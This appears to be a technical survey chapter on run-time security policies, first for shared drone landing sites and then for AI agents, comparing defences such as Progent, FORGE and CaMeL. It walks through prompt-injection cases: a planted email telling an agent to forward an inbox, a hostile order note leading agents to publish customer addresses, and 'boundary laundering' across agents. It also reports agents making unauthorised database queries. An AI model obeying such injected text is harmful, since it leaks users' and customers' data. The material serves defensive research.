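### Policy changes in mid-action

A new policy can arrive while a drone is landing. Suppose version 13 forbids landings in winds above 8 m/s, and drone A is three metres above the pad in a 9 m/s wind. Applying the new rule immediately would make the drone climb away in a strong wind, which may be more dangerous than landing. The change procedure must therefore specify which actions may finish under the old rules. In the earlier example, version 13 applied only to later requests.

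Two policies that are each safe when every machine uses the same one can be unsafe when some machines use one and some use the other. Suppose version 12 of a landing policy gives priority to drones from the north, and version 13 gives it to drones from the east. Drone A comes from the north and still uses version 12, while drone B comes from the east and already uses version 13. Each has priority under its own version, so neither yields and they can collide over the landing pad.

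The site can prevent this by switching in stages:

1. It sends version 13 to every drone and waits for each to confirm receipt.
2. It stops granting clearances under version 12.
3. It waits for the last of those clearances to end, which takes up to 30 seconds plus an allowance for clock errors, and for any landing in progress to finish.
4. It activates version 13 and starts granting clearances again.

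A drone that never confirms would hold up the change indefinitely, so the site also needs a way to exclude it. The site loses about half a minute of landings each time it runs the procedure, which is acceptable once a day but not if an adaptive policy changes every minute.

### Lost contact and compromised decision points

A drone that loses contact with the decision point needs rules it can apply alone. Hamad and Steinhorst argue that a central security team cannot protect moving vehicles by itself, because connections fail, data from many vehicles take time to process and responses can take days or weeks. They recommend that each vehicle be able to respond locally while sharing some information with the centre. At the landing site, a drone without contact could finish a landing that was almost complete, and otherwise fly to an alternative site. Each firm would have a different alternative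 site so that their fallbacks do not conflict.

A compromised decision point is more dangerous, because honest enforcement points will carry out its orders. It could clear two drones at once or refuse every request from one firm. As with the monitors described earlier, four decision points could tolerate one compromised member if each decision required three votes. A simpler precaution is to give each enforcement point a few rules that no remote decision can override, such as never descending when the drone's own camera shows an occupied pad. These rules would prevent many collisions but would not stop a decision point from favouring one firm. The firms could detect favouritism by comparing signed records of requests and answers.

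### Dynamic assurance cases

Each policy change needs a justification that others can inspect. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. A dynamic assurance case changes along with the system.

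Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, present ENTRUST, a method in which engineers build part of an assurance case before deployment and leave gaps for evidence about configurations the system will choose later. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that adjusts its speed and switches sensors on and off. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 metres, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. When a sensor's measurement rate changes, the software looks for a configuration that meets these requirements and adds the evidence to the case. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle must stop.

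ENTRUST assumes that the requirements and the underlying vehicle are correct. Applying such a method to the original landing contracts could produce a complete assurance case for a site where a drone can falsely report that it has left the pad.

The University of Tulsa's *Security Assurance for Adaptive System* describes two loops, one that adapts the system and one that updates its security assurance cases. A new defence may require a new assurance argument, which may have a weakness that requires the system to adapt again. The Tulsa researchers say that testing and formal analysis are typically too slow to use at run time. ENTRUST does verify configurations at run time, but it chooses among settings that engineers have already modelled, and software that repairs its own code is much harder to check in two seconds.

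For the change to the wind limit, the case might claim that drones can land safely in winds of up to 8 m/s. It would cite flight tests and state that the tests used the current type of drone. It should also list what would count against the claim, such as a drone drifting more than a metre during a landing. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy that identifies such challenges in advance so that monitors can detect them. The paper's own method uses run-time evidence to raise or lower a numerical confidence in each claim.

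*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a change in conditions may invalidate the data behind a run-time threshold even if the system remains safe. If the firms switch to lighter drones, for example, the flight tests no longer support the 8 m/s limit. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that finds which parts of an assurance case a change affects and uses costs to help decide which evidence to renew first.

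*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three difficulties in keeping a case up to date: an overload of live evidence, the computing needed to revise arguments, and a lack of common standards. Security adds another, because an adversary can influence the evidence. A thousand uneventful landings would raise confidence in the policy even if an adversary had compromised a drone and was waiting for the best moment to attack.

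### Verifying an adaptive policy

A policy that changes in response to events is itself an adaptive system. It may contain errors, learn from manipulated data or interact badly with the machines it governs. If a second adaptive program checks the policy, someone has to check that program too.

Engineers can stop this regress by proving that a range of settings is safe, as with the cap on the two drones' reaction strengths. For instance, they could prove that the pad rule holds for every clearance period from 5 to 30 seconds and have a small, unchanging program reject any other period. People still have to approve changes to the range.

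Siewe's algebra supports a similar approach for whole policies, because refining a policy, like refining a system, never adds possible runs. For several of the operators, Siewe proves that refining the parts also refines the combination. If a joint policy consists of day rules followed by night rules, engineers can replace the night rules with a refinement and keep any trace property they have proved. They must check that a system can implement the replacement, because a policy that no run can satisfy refines every policy.

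The refinement paradox still applies to secrets. If the policy learns to give firm A longer clearances when its drones serve distant customers, it can stay within the proven range and still reveal something about their addresses.

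## Run-time security policies for AI agents

A drone's landing request has a few fixed fields, and a decision point can check each one. AI agents mostly send each other free text, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider essential for agents to take on new kinds of task. Agents also hand work to one another. When firm A's scheduling agent asks a booking agent to reserve a pad, the booking agent needs some of the scheduling agent's authority, and it may pass that authority on to another agent.

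The most serious difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The user's request, a web page and a message from another agent all reach it as text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should obey.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone words an input so that a language model follows unintended instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user types the instructions, from indirect injection, where an attacker hides them in an email, document or web page that the agent reads. Indirect injection is the bigger problem for groups of agents, because they constantly read what others have written.

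*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in Alice's email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent cannot ignore all instructions in emails, because the legitimate list also arrived in one.

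Training models to resist such attacks helps but does not stop them all. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Even at 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Many designers therefore enforce the policy in ordinary software outside the model.

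### Checking each tool call

Agents act through tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "post notice". A tool call has a name and arguments, so a program can check it even when the conversation around it is free text.

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule consists of a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe runs by agents that execute code, and added only milliseconds of delay.

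Progent fits the rules to each task:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first rules. In the email example, they allow only a search for Alice's to-do list.
2. A program checks every tool call, applying rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them. It blocks any call that no rule covers and tells the agent why, so that the agent can carry on with the task.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose new rules.
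4. A solver compares the set of calls allowed by the old policy, *A*(*P*), with the set allowed by the new one, *A*(*P*′). If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

The to-do list leads the model to propose access to recent emails and Slack, which needs approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model can narrow the Slack rule to that recipient without approval. If the malicious email causes the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the solver detects that the rule would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

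Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks and 35 attack goals in banking, travel, Slack and office work. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, where the agent completed about as many tasks as before, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB. These tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so they measure how well the model wrote the rules rather than how well the approval step works. When a person reviewed the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions that needed approval.

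### A leak made of permitted calls

Suppose a dispatcher at firm A wants a public notice about today's late deliveries. A records agent can read orders, and a notices agent can post on firm A's website. An employee of firm B has placed an order and written in its delivery notes that notices must give the address of every late order.

| Step | Call | Rule for that call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The records agent reads the late orders | It may read orders |
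| 2 | The records agent sends the notices agent a summary to publish | It may message firm A's other agents |
| 3 | The notices agent posts the summary | It may post notices |

An AI agent can publish a notice that reveals customers' addresses even when each of its calls obeys the rule for that call. The joint rule in Spera's hypergraph covers this combination of reading and publishing. A stricter rule could block text that looks like an address, but it would miss a summary that might refer to "the blue house opposite the mill".

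The check on step 3 can catch the leak only if it has information from step 1. The next table shows what information the agents must pass to each other in each design.

| Design | Result | What must reach the check on the notices agent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for each call | Misses the leak | Nothing |
| Forbidden combinations | Blocks the post | The actions already taken for this task |
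| Dependency graph | Blocks the post | The earlier events that influenced the summary |
| Data labels | Blocks the post | Who may read the summary |

### Rules that take account of history

Muruaga's system forbids combinations of actions within a session, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. It describes an agent's authority by four sets: the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle and the combinations *X* it may not perform. When an agent delegates to another agent whose role has its own limits, software outside the models calculates the new authority as

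(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Delegation can therefore remove permissions and add prohibitions, but never the reverse. The record of past actions stays with the task across agents, so the notices agent cannot post after the records agent has read the orders.

Muruaga imitated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs. Data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the system and in none with it. However, the list of forbidden combinations has to be complete. On a third benchmark, InjecAgent, the full list blocked all 544 attempts at data theft, but removing one pair let 39.9 per cent through. The system also keeps a separate history for each session, so it misses an attacker who reads data in one session and posts it in another.

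Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead record which messages and tool results could have influenced each action. In simplified notation, one rule in their system, FORGE, is

deny(*a*) ← external(*a*) ∧ tainted(*a*) ∧ secret(*a*).

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The label "secret" spreads in the same way. The notice depends on the summary, which depends on confidential orders and the hostile delivery note, so the notice is both secret and tainted, and FORGE blocks it. If none of the input were untrusted, this rule would allow the notice even if a model had included an address by mistake.

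FORGE also enforces policies across agents. In a system of five agents that study the side effects of drugs, agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE. With FORGE, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. Each approval applied only to the agent session that obtained it.

### Labels that follow data

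CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, CaMeL works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. When the program needs to process untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
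4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against policies, which are ordinary Python functions.

If a value depends on *x* and *y*, a cautious system combines their labels like this:

sources = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)
readers = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

It allows a call only if everyone who would see the result is a permitted reader. In the delivery example, the hostile note cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model put addresses in the summary. Because only firm A's staff may read the orders, only they may read the summary, so the public post fails the check.

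That check works only if the label reaches the notices agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. In the applicant database, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text became trusted when it passed from one agent to another.

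The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any of their text depends on a tool's output. The data keep their labels and never reach the receiving agent's privileged model. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL.

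These tests used no policies about who may read data, so they measured only whether injected text could change what the agents did. In the delivery example, separating instructions from data would not remove the addresses from the summary, so Firm A also needs the rule about who may read data.

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, CaMeLoT can check it with a model checker before any tool runs. The check can require every path through the plan to close each security incident it opens, a liveness property that halting an agent cannot enforce. If the check fails, the planning model receives the counterexample and tries to repair the plan.

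### Security gained and work lost

| System and test | Attack success | Tasks completed | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | A language model; people can add rules and review expansions |
| FORGE with dependency rules, AgentDojo | 25.2% → 1.7% | 79% → 57% | People, or a model whose translation needs checking |
| FORGE with data labels, AgentDojo | 25.2% → 1.5% | 79% → 32% | People |
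| Muruaga, AgentDojo data theft | 75–100% → 0% | About 84% → 76%, with attacks present | People, for each area of work |
| CaMeL on each agent, multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on a separate industrial benchmark | A model writes the plan; no data policies in the test |
| Multi-CaMeL, same tests | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points lower on that benchmark | As above |

The results in the table cannot be used to rank the systems, because their tests differ. Progent and FORGE both used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, yet attack success without a defence was 39.9 per cent in one study and 25.2 per cent in the other. Muruaga's figure for completed tasks assumes that a person approves some blocked actions, and it falls to about 70 per cent without those approvals.

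Fixed benchmarks can also make newer models look safer than they are. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of the selected AgentDojo attacks worked on a recent model, but newly generated ones succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time. CaMeL cut the success rate to 2.5 per cent, but the agent completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence, it completed 90 per cent, while 7.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

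Checking a call is fast. Muruaga's check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, and FORGE's median was also under a millisecond. Agents take longer when they retry after a refusal. In AgentDojo runs that also repeated the user's request as a reminder, the average time rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 seconds with FORGE's dependency rules and to 10.2 seconds with its data labels.

### Coarse rules

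Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded agent runs against general rules, such as requiring approval before any payment or deletion, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. In banking they flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because ordinary banking tasks involve payments. The recordings rarely showed whether anyone had approved an action, so the rules mostly just detected risky kinds of action.

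More specific rules can check where a payee's details came from, but an attacker can forge the evidence of their source. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of this check in 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the tool lookup that produced it stopped the forgery without flagging more harmless runs.

Labels can be too coarse as well. A notice that one delivery is 40 minutes late also comes from confidential orders, so strict labels would block it. Firm A could use an ordinary program that reads only the time fields and outputs the number of late orders and the longest delay. Firm A could safely label this output public, because neither the customer's notes nor a language model affects it. Security researchers call this kind of controlled release declassification.

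Without declassification, restrictive labels tend to spread until agents can do little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in groups of agents with memory. If all messages pass through one coordinator, the label on a single secret can spread to the coordinator and then to whatever it passes on. Direct links between agents reduce the spread but give defenders more links to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and twenty have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Even with the best layout, the agents lost some usefulness, so they conclude that declassification is necessary.

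Several 2026 designs try to limit this loss. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels across messages between agents and releases data only if the task needs it and the recipient is authorised. A model's explanation cannot remove a label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets an agent that has read untrusted data keep using tools within limits set by the labels, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools. Better models also reduce the loss, because most of CaMeL's failed tasks involved a plan that did not anticipate what the tools would return. On the industrial benchmark, CaMeL lowered the scores of the two strongest models by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 21.6 on average.

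### Rules written by models

People cannot write a new policy for every request, and a model that writes policies for them may write bad ones. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots, about 96 per cent of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazardous actions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a further objection to Progent, that hostile text in a tool's output could cause the model to loosen the rules. The solver in Progent's current version prevents this if someone competent reviews each expansion of the policy, but it cannot detect whether the first policy was already too permissive. Palumbo and colleagues instead fix the policy before the agents start. A model may translate the policy from English, but people then need to check that every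 requirement has a rule and every rule is based on a requirement. Fixing the policy in advance keeps hostile text away from it but makes the system less flexible for new tasks.

### Channels the labels miss

Labels can miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. Suppose a program posts "delays in the north" if a secret address is in the north and "delays in the east" otherwise. Neither message contains text from the address, so a system that tracks only copied data may label both as public. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, the system whose label policy FORGE tested, does not cover such leaks. CaMeL's interpreter also misses some dependencies of this kind. The LLMbda calculus offers a stronger guarantee, a probabilistic form of noninterference, although a program can still leak information by whether it finishes.

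Information can also leave through places that carry no labels, as it did through the package repository in the July 2026 incident. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line environment for agents, stores labels with files so that they persist between agent sessions. FORGE can check only the channels that engineers have connected to it. In its AgentDojo tests, the attacks that still took effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

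Paraphrases are easier to detect if the checker has a list of the records an agent has read. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that compares outgoing text with those records, so it could recognise a paraphrase such as "the blue house opposite the mill". But the comparison uses a language model, so it can make mistakes.

### Delegation and identity

Labels control where data may go, but an agent also needs proof that it may act for someone. Online services commonly use OAuth, a standard in which a server issues a token that lists what a program may do for a user. *AIP* (2026) notes that MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth, and that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, supports token exchange. With token exchange, an agent trades its token for one that another agent can use.

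The standard can record who acted for whom, as Muruaga points out, so *AIP* goes too far in saying that the new token keeps no record of the original chain of authority. But the record does not narrow permissions at each step, and a token that permits reading orders and posting notices does not forbid combining the two actions.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes two kinds of token, macaroons and Biscuit, whose permissions any holder can narrow but nobody can widen. Firm A's scheduling agent could take a token for booking any pad, restrict it to one rooftop before noon, and pass it to the booking agent. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the restricted token it passes on. Whenever an agent uses a token, the system checks every signature and restriction back to the original grant, and checks that no token in that chain has been withdrawn. If firm A withdraws the scheduling agent's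 token, the booking agent's token stops working too.

The booking agent may also hold authority from another source. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA. Like Siewe's rules for delegated rights, VERA lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid.

These mechanisms are not yet standardized. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every server along a chain of agents trace a request back to the person who started it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies the harder problem of defining a task precisely enough for software to enforce and clearly enough for users to understand. For example, the dispatcher wanted a notice that would help waiting customers, but a token that permits posting notices also permits posting one that lists their addresses.

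### Agents with different owners

If a firm owns both agents, it can make them use the same labels and keep one shared history. It cannot do this when its purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent. *AIP* notes that OAuth servers in different organisations cannot verify each other's tokens without a prior arrangement. The firms also need to agree on what labels mean, since one firm might let subcontractors read a "confidential" document and the other might not.

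Even with a shared vocabulary, firm A depends on the supplier to obey its labels. Remote attestation could show which software the supplier's agent is running, but not what the supplier's staff do with the data. Firm A can enforce its own policy only until it sends the data, so it should check outgoing messages and send no more than the task requires.

Incoming messages are difficult because firm A's agent has to respond to the supplier's offers, even though firm A should treat the supplier's text as untrusted. One solution is to extract only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, and let the agent accept, refuse or make a counter-offer within limits firm A has set. The supplier can still influence which of these the agent chooses, but cannot make it do anything else, such as disclose firm A's customer list.

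Multi-CaMeL does not yet cover this case, because it assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave agents that negotiate as equals or share memory to future work. Rules about combinations of actions are similarly limited, because neither firm sees the other's history. Sharing those histories could reveal a harmful sequence of actions across the two firms but, as with the drones' monitoring records, could also leak their secrets.
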